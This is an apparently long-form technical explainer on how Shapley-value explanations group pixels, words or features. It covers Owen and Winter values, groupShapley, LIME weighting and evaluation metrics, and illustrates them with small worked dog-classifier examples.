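# Grouping pixels, words and features to make Shapley explanations computable

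## Why Shapley explanations group their inputs

A Shapley explanation divides the output of a machine-learning model among the parts of its input. Suppose an image classifier gives a photograph a probability of 0.9 for "sheep". The explanation assigns each part of the photograph a positive or negative number, and the numbers add up to the difference between 0.9 and the classifier's output on an empty reference image. Lloyd Shapley published the division rule in 1953 as a way to share a group's winnings among its members. Štrumbelj and Kononenko later applied it to individual predictions, and in 2017 Lundberg and Lee brought several explanation methods together under the name SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), as Sarpong and Commey recount in their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026). SHAP is also the name of an open-source library that computes these explanations.

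Each part added to the input doubles the computation needed for an exact Shapley explanation. A photograph may have a million pixels, so image explainers first group pixels into regions, and text explainers group word fragments into words, phrases or sentences. Someone has to choose these groups before computing any scores, and different groupings can produce quite different scores for the same model and photograph.

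### The Shapley value

A cooperative game has a set of n players and a value function v that assigns a worth to every set of players, or coalition. In an explanation, the players are the units that receive scores, such as pixels, patches (square cells of a fixed grid), superpixels (connected regions of similar pixels found by a segmentation algorithm), words, or the columns of a table. The worth v(S) of a coalition S is the model's output when the input keeps only the players in S.

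When player i joins a coalition S, the worth changes by v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S). This change is the player's marginal contribution, and it depends on who is there already. Shapley's rule averages over that dependence. Let the players enter one at a time and note what each adds on entering; the Shapley value of a player is the average of these additions over all possible orders of entry. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described it as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". The same average, with the orders sorted by the coalition that player i finds on entering, is

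$$\varphi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

where N is the set of all players. The fraction is the probability that, in a random order, exactly the members of S come before i.

Rozemberczki, Watson and colleagues (2022), in *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning*, work through a game with three players. Alone, the players are worth 7, 11 and 14. Players 1 and 2 together are worth 18, players 1 and 3 are worth 21, players 2 and 3 are worth 23, and all three are worth 25. Player 1 adds 7 when it joins first, 7 when it joins only player 2 (18 − 11) or only player 3 (21 − 14), and 2 when it joins both (25 − 23). It joins last in two of the six possible orders, so its Shapley value, the average over all six, is (4 × 7 + 2 × 2)/6 = 32/6, or about 5.3. The other two players receive 50/6 and 68/6, and the three values sum to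 25.

Efficiency means that the scores of all players add up to the worth of the full set. Linearity means that if one game is the sum of two others, each player's score in it is the sum of that player's scores in the other two. Symmetry gives equal scores to two players who add the same amount to every coalition. The null-player property gives a score of zero to a player who never adds anything.

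The Shapley value is the only rule with all four properties. To see why, take a game whose value is 1 if every member of some team T is present and 0 otherwise. Players outside T never add anything, so they get zero. The members of T are interchangeable and must share the whole value, so each gets 1 divided by the size of T. Every game is a weighted sum of such team games, so linearity fixes the scores in every game. The argument also shows that the Shapley value splits an interaction, meaning a part of the output that appears only when several players are present together, equally among those players. The scores therefore depend on how the input is divided into players. For example, if a segmentation algorithm cuts one member of the team into two, the same value is split among more players.

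### Masking and the baseline

Most models need a value for every input, so an explainer cannot simply remove a player. Instead, it masks the player by overwriting it with other content, called the baseline. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (Lin, Covert and Lee, 2023) lists three common conventions. An explainer can use one fixed baseline, such as grey, or it can average the model's output over replacement values drawn either from the whole dataset or from the dataset given what remains visible. The last option keeps the masked input realistic, but it requires estimates that are harder to make and more prone to error, and explainers for images mostly use fixed content. *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (Teneggi, Luster and Sulam, 2022) uses the average of the training images. SHAP's worked example, *Explain ResNet50 using the Partition explainer*, fills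 the hidden regions of a photograph by inpainting and offers blurring as an alternative.

Shapley scores depend on the baseline. Sarpong and Commey use a model that multiplies two numbers, f = x₁x₂, at the input (1, 1). With the baseline (0, 0), changing either number alone leaves the output at 0, so each number scores ½. If the baseline is (1, 0), the first number already has its input value, so it scores 0 and the second scores 1. Both sets of scores are correct. The formula for the Shapley value also assumes that an empty coalition is worth nothing, and explainers meet this condition by subtracting the output on the fully masked input. The scores therefore add up to the prediction minus the baseline output, so a reader needs to know the baseline to understand what the total represents.

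Masking also makes the scores depend on how the model behaves on inputs that never occur. Lin and colleagues show that two models can agree on every realistic input and still receive different scores under a fixed baseline, because they may disagree on partly greyed-out photographs. The shape and size of the players also affect the scores, because they determine what those photographs look like.

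### What the exact calculation costs

The Shapley formula needs v(S) for every coalition S of the n players. There are 2ⁿ coalitions, and each one takes a run of the model. The same runs can be used for every player, so a complete set of scores takes 2ⁿ runs, and adding one player doubles that number. The times below assume one millisecond per run.

| Players | Model calls | Time at 1 ms per call |
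|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 1 second |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 17 minutes |
| 50 | about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | about 36,000 years |
| 100 | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ | about 4 × 10¹⁹ years |

Exact Shapley values are thus easy to compute for ten superpixels but out of reach for the hundred pixels of a 10×10 image. Teneggi and colleagues estimate that this image would take about 3 × 10¹³ years even if each model call took an unrealistically short one nanosecond (the arithmetic gives closer to 4 × 10¹³). Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at about 20 players. Faster hardware has barely raised that limit, and *Leverage-Enhanced Sampling Owen Method for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) still reports exact values only for datasets with few features. Ensembles of decision trees are an exception, because an algorithm called TreeSHAP can use their structure to compute exact values in a reasonable time.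 An explainer that can only feed inputs to a neural network and read the outputs has no such shortcut.

Sampling avoids the exponential computation by averaging each player's marginal contribution over randomly drawn orders of the players. This estimate of the Shapley value is unbiased, and its error shrinks as the sample grows. But with a million pixels as players, a single order still takes a million model calls.

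### Two reasons to group

The most obvious reason to group inputs is to reduce computation. The Shapley formula applies unchanged when groups of features are the players, and it gives each group a score called its group value. In *groupShapley* (2021), an example with 50 features in 5 groups reduces the computation by a factor of 2⁴⁵, or more than 10¹³. All four properties still hold, but among groups: the group values sum to the prediction minus the baseline, and two groups with equal contributions get equal scores. The group values don't show how much each member of a group contributes. *groupShapley* acknowledges that a group can hide the contribution of a single feature, but considers the risk worth taking when there are many features.

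Grouping would still be useful with unlimited computation, because a single pixel rarely means anything to a reader, and removing one reveals little about the model. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), who introduced *RISE*, an early method that explains images by random masking, warn that masking pixels independently can have adversarial effects, where slight changes in pixel values greatly change the classifier's confidence. They instead mask with small coarse grids, which they enlarge and smooth. Teneggi and colleagues found a lower limit on useful block size in photographs of blood smears, where their classifier looks for malaria parasites at a particular stage. Their method still picked out the infected cell with blocks somewhat smaller than the cell, but the map broke down at 5×5 pixels, because such a small piece of a cell is not enough for the classifier to recognise it. In the same 1,200×1,600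 images, the maps from two SHAP explainers that score single pixels looked blank because the coloured dots were too small to see. Text has a similar problem, since language models split words into sub-word tokens, and part of a word is seldom evidence of anything.

These reasons for grouping lead to different choices of groups. The amount of computation depends only on the number of players, so ten large regions take little computation wherever their borders run. But the borders determine what a score means, and a region that covers half a sheep and a lot of meadow gets one score for both. In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) argue that segmentation is part of the explanation method rather than a neutral preparation for it, because it determines what each unit stands for, how many units there are, and whether hiding one produces a plausible picture.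 Their argument concerns LIME, which fits a linear model to a classifier's outputs on randomly masked images, but it applies equally to Shapley explanations, whose players do the same job as LIME's regions.

### Three designs

The simplest design divides the input once into a flat set of groups and scores them. With ten or so groups, the explainer can compute exact group values, and with more it estimates them by sampling. The main weakness of fixed segments, according to *ShapBPT* (Rashid, Amparore and colleagues, 2026), is that the calculation cannot revise them, so the explanation is poor if the segmentation misses the relevant region.

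A partition tree lets the explainer choose how finely to group the input as it runs. The tree divides the whole input into blocks, the blocks into smaller blocks, and so on down to single pixels or words. The explainer starts at the top with a fixed evaluation budget, the number of model calls it may make for one input. In the version that Rashid and colleagues describe, it repeatedly splits the block with the largest total score, using two model calls per split, until the budget runs out. Large areas with little effect on the model's output stay whole, while areas with more effect are divided finely. SHAP's partition explainer works within a tree in this way and computes nested Owen values. Unlike Shapley values, these count only the orders in which the members of a group enter one after another, which reduces the number of model calls. Expanding a balanced binary tree to depth d takes on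 the order of 4^d calls, according to Rashid and colleagues, so a tree with 1,024 end blocks (depth 10) needs about a million, whereas 1,024 separate players would need 2¹⁰²⁴. A million is still a lot, and most explanations stop far short of it. The tree may ignore the content of the image, as when an axis-aligned tree halves rectangles along their longer side, or it may follow colours and contours. In either case its borders are fixed in advance, and the budget only limits how far down the explainer gets.

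The third design, h-Shap by Teneggi and colleagues, also works downwards but discards blocks along the way. It cuts the image into four quadrants and computes their exact Shapley values as a four-player game, which takes 16 model calls. It then repeats this inside every quadrant whose score exceeds a threshold and discards the other quadrants entirely. The search ends at a minimum block size, and the final map gives all surviving blocks the same score. Discarding a quadrant is safe if an area without the thing the classifier looks for has no relevant part. This assumption is reasonable for one infected cell among healthy ones, but much less secure when the classifier responds to the arrangement of a whole scene.

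### How studies measure an explanation

Studies that compare groupings usually score explanations on faithfulness, localisation, or both. Faithfulness is how well the explanation agrees with the way the model responds when its input changes. Localisation is how well the highlighted area matches an area that people have marked.

Petsiuk and colleagues introduced deletion and insertion curves to measure faithfulness. Deletion removes pixels from the image in order of score, highest first, and plots the probability of the predicted class against the fraction removed. A good explanation makes the probability fall early, so a smaller area under the curve is better. Insertion starts from an obscured image and restores the pixels in the same order, so a larger area is better. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) interprets a deletion area of 0.27 for a photograph of an albatross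 to mean that about 27% of the pixels must be removed before the class is lost. This is exact only if the probability stays at 1 up to that point and then drops to 0, but it gives a rough sense of scale. When the explanation scores regions, each step removes or restores whole regions. Rashid and colleagues write AUC⁻ for the deletion area and AUC⁺ for the insertion area, and they rescale the outputs to run from 0 to 1 so that every image counts equally.

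These curves need a baseline as well. Petsiuk and colleagues delete pixels by setting them to a constant colour, because a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings. They insert pixels onto a blurred copy of the image, because the sharp edges of a region on a plain canvas may influence the classifier. They note that a classifier can label an oval patch as a balloon. The blurred start raised the insertion scores of every method they tried. Areas under the curves from studies with different baselines are therefore not comparable, even for the same classifier.

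Intersection-over-union (IoU) is the standard measure of localisation. It divides the area shared by the highlight and the marked region by the total area they cover, so 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no overlap. Because an explanation gives every pixel a score, computing IoU requires a cut-off above which pixels count as highlighted. Rashid and colleagues compute IoU at every cut-off and report the area under the resulting curve (AU-IoU) and its highest point (max-IoU). Max-IoU somewhat overstates every method's performance, because finding the best cut-off requires the marked region itself. Teneggi and colleagues use F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the highlight inside the marked region) and recall (the share of the marked region that the highlight covers). For a single highlight and a single region, F1 can be calculated from IoU and is usually higher. For example, an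 IoU of 0.5 corresponds to an F1 of 0.67.

An explanation can score well on faithfulness to the model and badly on overlap with the object. If a classifier recognises cars by the road beneath them, a faithful explanation highlights the road and overlaps poorly with the outline of the car.

Local R² is a narrower test. Shapley scores and LIME weights both describe the model by a sum, in which each visible player adds its own amount, and R² measures how closely this sum matches the model's actual outputs on masked inputs. It is 1 when they match exactly, and close to 0 when the sum does no better than always guessing the average. Telnoff and colleagues report it for LIME's linear model as a measure of local fidelity. Interactions between players keep R² below 1, as in the multiplying model, whose output is 1 when both numbers are present and 0 when either or both are masked. The best linear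 fit to these four outputs, weighted equally, has an R² of two thirds, and the interaction between the two numbers accounts for the remaining third of the variation.

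## One small game worked with and without groups

In this example, a classifier can find three pieces of evidence in a photograph of a dog: an ear, a muzzle and a tail. The ear and the muzzle are parts of the head. The classifier outputs "dog" with probability 1 if at least one of the three is visible, and with probability 0 if all three are masked. Real classifiers give less tidy numbers, but these are easy to follow by hand.

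When the three pieces are separate players, whichever enters first adds 1 and the other two add nothing. Each piece enters first in two of the six possible orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3. If the ear and the muzzle instead form a single player, the head, only two orders remain, head first or tail first, and each player has a value of 1/2. The classifier and the photograph are unchanged, but grouping has raised the tail's value from 1/3 to 1/2. It has also lowered the combined value of the ear and the muzzle from 2/3 to 1/2.

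The Owen value keeps the ear and the muzzle as separate players but counts only the four orders, out of six, in which they enter consecutively. The table shows which piece adds the 1 in each order, first for the classifier just described and then for a stricter one that outputs "dog" only when all three pieces are present.

| Order of entry | Head stays together | Any one piece is enough | All three are necessary |
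|---|---|---|---|
| ear, muzzle, tail | yes | ear | tail |
| muzzle, ear, tail | yes | muzzle | tail |
| tail, ear, muzzle | yes | tail | muzzle |
| tail, muzzle, ear | yes | tail | ear |
| ear, tail, muzzle | no | ear | muzzle |
| muzzle, tail, ear | no | muzzle | ear |

In the four orders that keep the head together, the ear adds the 1 once, the muzzle once and the tail twice. The Owen values are therefore 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2.

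The strict classifier has the same scores as the lenient one: 1/3 for each separate piece, 1/2 each for head and tail, and Owen values of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2 for the ear, muzzle and tail. The last piece to enter now gets the credit instead of the first, but reversing an order swaps its first and last pieces and keeps the ear next to the muzzle, so the counts are the same. None of the three kinds of score can distinguish the two classifiers, even though covering the tail leaves the lenient one's output at 1 and drops the strict one's to 0.

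Grouping does not change the players' scores in a purely additive model. If the ear always contributes 0.2, the muzzle 0.3 and the tail 0.4, whatever else is visible, each part adds the same amount in every order. The head then scores 0.5 as a group, and the Owen values are still 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Any change that grouping makes to the scores must therefore come from interactions between players.

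### Splitting the output into interaction terms

Every value function is a sum of interaction terms, one for each set T of players. The term d(T) is what is left of v(T) after subtracting the terms of all smaller sets inside T:

$$d(T)=v(T)-\sum_{\emptyset\neq S\subsetneq T}d(S),\qquad\text{so that}\qquad v(S)=\sum_{\emptyset\neq T\subseteq S}d(T)$$

For a single player, d is the output with only that player visible. For a pair, d is the output with both players visible minus the sum of their two single outputs. Game theorists call these terms Harsanyi dividends.

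In the lenient classifier, each piece has a term of 1. Two pieces together still produce 1, so each pair has a term of −1 to cancel the double counting. The three singles and three pairs then add up to 0, so the set of all three pieces has a term of +1, which brings the output back to 1. The strict classifier has only one non-zero term, d = 1 for the set of all three pieces. The additive model has terms only for single players.

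The interaction terms are the weights of the team games from the previous section, because d(T) is added only when every member of T is visible. By linearity, we only need to work out how each kind of score divides one term.

The Shapley value splits d(T) equally among the members of T, giving d(T)/|T| each. When whole groups are the players, all members of a group become visible at once, and the term appears when the last group with a member in T enters. Let m(T) be the number of groups with at least one member in T. These groups are interchangeable for this term, so each gets d(T)/m(T), however many members of T it contains.

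For the Owen value, picture a random order that keeps every group together. The player who completes T gets the term. Each of the m(T) groups is equally likely to be the last of them to enter, and within that group G each of the |T∩G| members of T is equally likely to be the last. A given member of T therefore completes it with probability 1/(m(T)·|T∩G|). Written out, with G as the group that contains player i, the three scores are

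$$\varphi_i=\sum_{T\ni i}\frac{d(T)}{|T|},\qquad \Phi_G=\sum_{T\cap G\neq\emptyset}\frac{d(T)}{m(T)},\qquad \omega_i=\sum_{T\ni i}\frac{d(T)}{m(T)\,|T\cap G|}$$

for the Shapley value, the group value and the Owen value. Khmelnitskaya and Yanovskaya (2005), in *Owen coalitional value without additivity axiom*, give the Owen value in this form. Applied to the lenient classifier, the formulas reproduce the scores from the table of orders.

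| Set T | d(T) | Ear, Shapley value | Head, group value | Ear, Owen value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ear | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| muzzle | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| tail | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ear, muzzle | −1 | −1/2 | −1 | −1/2 |
| ear, tail | −1 | −1/2 | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| muzzle, tail | −1 | 0 | −1/2 | 0 |
| all three | 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Total | 1 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

The ear's Shapley and Owen values differ only in the row for all three pieces. None of the pairs affects the difference, even the one that spans two groups.

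### When a group's value equals the sum of its members' values

The members of a group G together hold |T∩G| of the |T| equal shares that the Shapley value makes of a term, whereas the group value gives G one of m(T) shares. The gap between the two is

$$\sum_{i\in G}\varphi_i-\Phi_G=\sum_{T\cap G\neq\emptyset}d(T)\left(\frac{|T\cap G|}{|T|}-\frac{1}{m(T)}\right)$$

The group value equals the sum of its members' Shapley values exactly when this total is zero. The bracket is zero for every interaction that lies entirely inside G, and also when G contains exactly its even share of an interaction's players. For a pair of players from two different groups, for example, both fractions are 1/2. The two values can therefore differ only if there is an interaction among at least three players who are unevenly spread over the groups. The head contains two of the three pieces of evidence but is one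 of two groups, so the bracket is 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6. Both dog classifiers have d = 1 for all three pieces, so in both the sum of the head's parts exceeds its group value by exactly 1/6.

Gaps from different interactions can cancel in a particular model, but the equality holds in every possible model only if the grouping is trivial, with each player in its own group or all players in one group. Any other grouping has a group with at least two members and a player outside it. Two members of that group and the outside player form an uneven set like the one in the dog game.

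The gap between summed scores and group values can be large. If one group supplies 99 of the 100 players in an interaction and a second group supplies the last player, the first group gets 99% of the interaction term when its players' scores are summed, but half when each group is treated as a single player.

Both numbers are valid, but they depend on different choices. Cutting the dog's head into four pieces instead of two, each still sufficient for "dog", raises the head's summed score from 2/3 to 4/5 but leaves its group value at 1/2. The group value depends instead on how everything else is grouped. Splitting the tail into two separate players, each also sufficient, lowers the head's group value to 1/3.

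### groupShapley and its conditions

Martin Jullum, Annabelle Redelmeier and Kjersti Aas of the Norwegian Computing Center proposed using group values for tables with many columns in *groupShapley*. Their definition is the ordinary Shapley formula with groups in place of features:

$$\Phi_{G}=\sum_{\mathcal T\subseteq\mathcal G\setminus\{G\}}\frac{|\mathcal T|!\,(g-|\mathcal T|-1)!}{g!}\,\bigl[v(\mathcal T\cup G)-v(\mathcal T)\bigr]$$

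Here 𝒢 is the set of all g groups, and 𝒯 runs over the sets of groups that can come before G. The value function v is the model's average prediction over inputs that agree with the visible features, so the masked features take values consistent with the visible ones.

An alternative is to compute a Shapley value for every feature and add them up within each group. *groupShapley* rejects this because it requires the computation that grouping is supposed to avoid, and because Shapley values are unique, so the sums are generally not the Shapley values of the game between groups. *Stability theory of game-theoretic group feature explanations for machine learning models* (2021) calls such sums "trivial group explainers" because the grouping plays no part in the calculation.

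Jullum and his co-authors prove that the sum of the Shapley values of a group's features equals the group's own Shapley value under two conditions. The model must be a sum of separate functions, one for each group, and features in different groups must be statistically independent. Both scores then equal the group's function minus its average. Together, the two conditions remove every interaction term that spans more than one group. They are sufficient but not necessary, because an interaction between just two features in different groups doesn't make the two scores differ.

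Independence matters because this choice of v can produce interactions that the model lacks. Suppose three features always have the same value, and a model uses only the first. Seeing any one of them reveals the prediction, so v reaches its maximum with one feature visible. This is the same game as the lenient dog classifier's, and each feature has a Shapley value of 1/3 of the total, although the model doesn't use two of them. The first two features' scores add up to 2/3 of the total, but if those features form a group, the group's value is 1/2 of the total.

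*groupShapley* uses simulations to measure how much the two scores differ when the conditions fail. The simulations have ten normally distributed features and 100 test cases, with the features split either into groups of four, four and two or into five pairs. When products of two features from different groups were added to linear models, the scores still agreed as long as the features were uncorrelated, as the formula above predicts. Correlation between groups made the scores differ, more so with the three larger groups. The paper proposes that this is because larger groups add variance to the summed scores. Based on the formula, another reason may be that groups of four, four and two allow more lopsided interactions than five pairs do.

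A non-linear model whose interactions each involve two features from different groups showed a large gap even when the features were uncorrelated. The exact gap is zero, because the model has no interactions among three or more independent features. The scores were Monte Carlo averages over 1,000 random draws, and estimation error or a coding mistake is a more likely cause of the reported gap than the interactions.

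The method's main worked example uses car insurance data on 10,302 customers, with 23 features each. A random forest of 500 decision trees predicts whether a customer will make a claim, and the scores start from the average predicted probability, 0.273. Sorting the features into three groups (personal information, track record and the car) reduces the number of coalitions from 8,388,608 to 8.

For a 37-year-old father with one recent claim, a licence revoked within the past seven years and ten penalty points, track record raises the prediction significantly. For a 60-year-old doctor with a red sports car and three recent claims, track record also raises the risk and the car raises it slightly, while personal information lowers it. These explanations are plausible, but the example offers no other check on them. For a single mother of four, personal information raises the prediction most, and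 *groupShapley* describes this as unsurprising given her 27-mile drive to work and two children who drive. But the group contains thirteen features, including income, job and home value, and any of them may have raised her risk.

The user chooses the groups. *groupShapley* offers two strategies, grouping features by meaning or by statistical dependence, and suggests trying several groupings because there is no gold standard. The workshop paper *Efficient and simple prediction explanations with groupShapley*, by Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas, favors grouping by meaning, because clusters of correlated features may not correspond to anything a reader can name.

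In their largest example, Jullum and colleagues predict inflammatory bowel disease from 22,283 gene measurements per patient. They group the genes using a standard catalogue of 50 gene sets. The fitted model uses genes from 23 of these sets, which together contain 4,834 genes. Because 23 groups have more than eight million coalitions, they sampled 5,000 and accepted some error. One set of genes, linked to inflammation, received visibly different scores in patients with Crohn's disease and patients with ulcerative colitis, although the model had learned only to separate sick from healthy people. The study that supplied the patient data had already reported that two genes in that set could distinguish the two diseases. This is not independent support because it rests on the same data, and the test group had only 27 people, so the finding is suggestive at most.

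*Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2021) addresses the same problem in networks that predict Alzheimer's disease and breast cancer stage. It adds up the approximate Shapley values of the individual genes in each set, then corrects for genes that belong to several sets. This keeps the detail for each gene and allows overlapping sets, which a game between separate groups does not. But a set's total depends partly on how many of its genes interact with genes in other sets. Neither paper compares its gene-set scores with those from the other approach.

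The shapr package for R and Python also includes the group approach (*shapr*, 2025). Readers who want scores for the single features inside a group can divide the group's value among them by applying Shapley's rule again. Jullum and colleagues point out that the resulting scores are Owen values.

### Owen's value in detail

Guillermo Owen introduced his value in 1977 for games in which some players have agreed beforehand to act together, as trade unions or parties do. Game theorists still call the groups unions. For a player i in group G, with g groups in total and Q(R) for all the players in a set R of other groups, the value is

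$$\omega_i=\sum_{R}\;\sum_{S\subseteq G\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|R|!\,(g-|R|-1)!}{g!}\cdot\frac{|S|!\,(|G|-|S|-1)!}{|G|!}\,\bigl[v(Q(R)\cup S\cup\{i\})-v(Q(R)\cup S)\bigr]$$

The first fraction is the probability that exactly the groups in R enter before G, and the second is the probability that exactly the members S of G enter before i. For the dog's ear, R is either empty or contains the tail, and S is either empty or contains the muzzle, so there are four combinations, each with weight 1/4. In the lenient classifier, adding the ear is worth 1 only when the photograph is empty, so the ear scores 1/4.

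Wiese (2010), in *Applied cooperative game theory*, writes the Owen value as a plain average over the orders that keep each group together. With k groups, the number of these orders is k! times the number of ways to arrange the players inside each group. For the dog, that gives 2! × 2! × 1! = 4. If every player is its own group, or all players form a single group, every order counts and the Owen value equals the ordinary Shapley value.

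Because other groups are always either fully visible or fully masked, the formula needs far fewer coalitions. A hundred players in ten groups of ten have about 1.3 × 10³⁰ coalitions, but the Owen values use only 5,233,664 of them. At one millisecond per model call, evaluating these takes just under an hour and a half. However, a player's Owen value doesn't reflect what happens when another group is partly visible. The tail's score depends only on how the classifier responds to the tail alone, the whole head, and both, so it would stay the same if the classifier behaved oddly whenever it saw a tail with just an ear.

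A second definition gives the same numbers in two steps. The groups first play against one another for their group values, and the members of each group then play an internal game to divide that group's value. In the internal game, a subset S is worth the group value its group would get if only S were present and all the other groups stayed complete. For the lenient classifier, the ear alone is worth 1/2 in the head's internal game, because it would get 1/2 in a game with the tail. The muzzle alone is also worth 1/2, and so are the two together. The ear therefore adds 1/2 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, which averages 1/4. For the strict classifier, the ear alone is worth 0 and both parts together are worth 1/2, so the ear again gets 1/4.

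The second step divides a group's value among its members using a game in which the other groups stay in play. Short accounts of the two steps are easy to misread on this point. *Fast Algorithms for Game-Theoretic Centrality Measures* (2015) describes the second step as dividing the group's value according to the Shapley value of the members, which could suggest a game played inside the group with everything else masked. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 only when the ear and tail are both visible. With the tail masked, no part of the head is worth anything, so that game would leave the head's 1/2 undivided. With the tail in play, the whole 1/2 goes to the ear.

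The members' Owen values always add up to the group value. For each interaction term d(T), the |T∩G| members each get d(T)/(m(T)·|T∩G|), so together they get d(T)/m(T), which is the group's share. This makes the Owen value useful for explanations at two levels of detail. Sussek and Heindorf (2026), in *Explaining Temporal Graph Predictions With Shapley Values*, explain neural networks that predict links in a changing network, such as which user will edit which page. Their first explainer scores whole events. To score an event's features, they used Owen values, because these add up to the event's score when computed exactly, while separate Shapley values for the features would not. They estimate the Owen values by sampling sets of other events and sets of features. The feature scores revealed that a widely used implementation of one such network read timestamps incorrectly.

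Owen derived his value from five axioms. Three of them, efficiency, additivity and the null-player property, are Shapley's, and the other two replace Shapley's single symmetry axiom. Symmetry within groups gives equal scores to two members of the same group who add the same amount to every coalition. Symmetry between groups gives equal totals to two groups that add the same amount to every coalition of whole groups. Owen's value is the only rule that satisfies all five axioms. The proof follows the one for the Shapley value, except in how it divides the worth of a team game. The two symmetry axioms give equal totals to the m(T) groups that meet T and equal scores to the members of T inside each group, so each member of T in group G gets 1/(m(T)·|T∩G|).

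The Owen value gives up symmetry between players in different groups. The ear and the tail are interchangeable as evidence for both dog classifiers, yet the tail scores twice as much because it is in a group by itself. In Owen's setting, this is justified because a union that negotiates as one party gets one party's share. Calvo and Gutiérrez (2013) describe the process as bargaining first among the unions and then inside each union over what it has won. The groups in a photograph come from a segmentation algorithm or a fixed grid, not from an agreement to negotiate together. Symmetry between groups therefore needs a different justification in image explanations, for instance that a reader would count each group as a single piece of evidence.

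Weighting each group by its size removes the distortion in the strict classifier but makes it worse in the lenient one. Game theorists have proposed rules of this kind. If the head counts double when the groups share an interaction term, then in the strict classifier the head gets 2/3 and the tail 1/3, so each piece gets 1/3 again. The lenient classifier has a negative term for the head and tail together, so the head's double share lowers its score to 1 − 2/3 = 1/3, while the tail's score rises to 2/3.

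Other work has looked for more convincing axioms that lead to the same value. Khmelnitskaya and Yanovskaya object that additivity is mathematically elegant but expresses no idea of fairness. They show that marginality can replace both additivity and the null-player property. Marginality means that a player's score depends only on what that player adds to each coalition, so if two models respond identically every time a patch becomes visible, the patch must have the same score in both. He, Shan and Zhou (2025), in *Highly mutually dependent unions and new axiomatizations of the Owen value*, weaken symmetry between groups instead. They require equal totals only when no player in either group adds anything without every player in the other, as with the head and tail of the strict classifier, and add another axiom about pairs of games to compensate. These results make the Owen value easier to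 accept but do not change its scores. By contrast, O-Shap, an image explainer covered in a later section, starts from altered axioms.

### Groups inside groups

Owen suggested in 1977 that a group might contain smaller, closer-knit groups. Eyal Winter developed the idea in *A Value for cooperative games with levels structure of cooperation* (1989), which shows that his value extends both Shapley's and Owen's. Players belong to blocks, blocks to larger blocks, and so on up to the whole set. A player's value is its average marginal contribution over the orders in which the members of every block, at every level, enter one after another. Outside explanation, *Precedence-Constrained Winter Value for Effective Graph Data Valuation* (2024) uses Winter's value to estimate how much parts of a graph contribute as training data.

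The interaction rule extends in the same way. The full amount d(T) starts at the top of the tree, and each block's share is divided equally among its sub-blocks that contain a member of T. With one level of groups, this reduces to Owen's formula. Suppose a segmentation cuts the dog's ear into a tip and a base, and each of the four pieces is now enough for "dog".

| Grouping | Ear tip | Ear base | Muzzle | Tail |
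|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| head as one group of three | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| ear as a group inside the head | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

All four pieces are equally good evidence, yet in the last row the tail scores four times as much as the tip of the ear. The axioms permit this because Winter's symmetry between blocks, as Khmelnitskaya and Yanovskaya state it, applies only to blocks that belong to the same larger block at every higher level, and the first split separates the ear tip from the tail.

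SHAP's partition explainer uses trees in which every block splits in two. If several pieces of evidence in a block are each enough for the model's prediction, a split that leaves at least one on each side halves all their scores, so the scores depend on where the cuts fall. Suppose a photograph shows three identical dogs in a row and a classifier needs to see only one of them. If the first cut separates the third dog from the other two, and a later cut separates those two, the scores are 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. If the first cut instead separates the first dog from the other two, the scores are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, although the dogs, the classifier and the formula are the same.

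## Fixed image regions as players

The design with one flat set of regions started with LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) in 2016, a year before SHAP appeared. LIME's scores are not Shapley values, but changing the weights in its regression turns them into Shapley values.

### From photograph to coloured regions

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, demonstrate LIME on a photograph of a dog with an acoustic guitar, classified by Google's Inception network. A segmentation algorithm first divides the photograph into regions called superpixels. LIME then makes altered copies, keeping a random number of randomly chosen regions in each and greying out the rest. The network returns a probability for every copy, say for the class "electric guitar". LIME records each copy as a row of ones and zeros, marking which regions are visible, and fits a linear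 model that predicts the probability from the row. A region's coefficient estimates how much the probability rises when the region is visible. LIME then colours each region by its coefficient, often green for positive and red for negative.

Ribeiro and colleagues kept only ten regions. They selected these with Lasso, a regression with a penalty that pushes weak coefficients to zero, and then refitted the ten by ordinary least squares. The regions for "electric guitar" included the fretboard, which makes the network's mistake understandable. Explaining one of the network's predictions took around ten minutes.

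Copies that resemble the original photograph count for more in the fit. LIME gives a copy z the weight

$$\pi_x(z)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{D(x,z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

where D is a distance between the copy and the original x, and the kernel width σ sets how quickly the weight falls. Knab, Marton and Bartelt (2024), in *Beyond Pixels*, describe a version for images in which D is the Euclidean distance between rows of ones and zeros. D² is then the number of hidden regions, so with σ = 1 each further hidden region divides the weight by about 2.7.

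Software packages make different choices here. deel-ai's implementation defaults to Euclidean distance, a width of 45 and 150 copies. The visualime library compares the rows by cosine similarity, but its *Image segmentation* guide warns that this is a poor measure when regions differ greatly in size. Each region gets one entry in a row of ones and zeros, whether it is a small speck or the whole sky.

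The two dog classifiers from the previous section show how much the width σ matters. The lenient one outputs 1 if the ear, the muzzle or the tail is visible, and the strict one only if all three are. Three pieces give only eight copies, so the fit can use all of them. With σ = 1, each piece gets a coefficient of 0.07 for the lenient classifier and 0.53 for the strict one. With a very large σ, all copies count equally and each piece gets 0.25 for both classifiers. Each piece's Shapley value is 1/3 for both classifiers.

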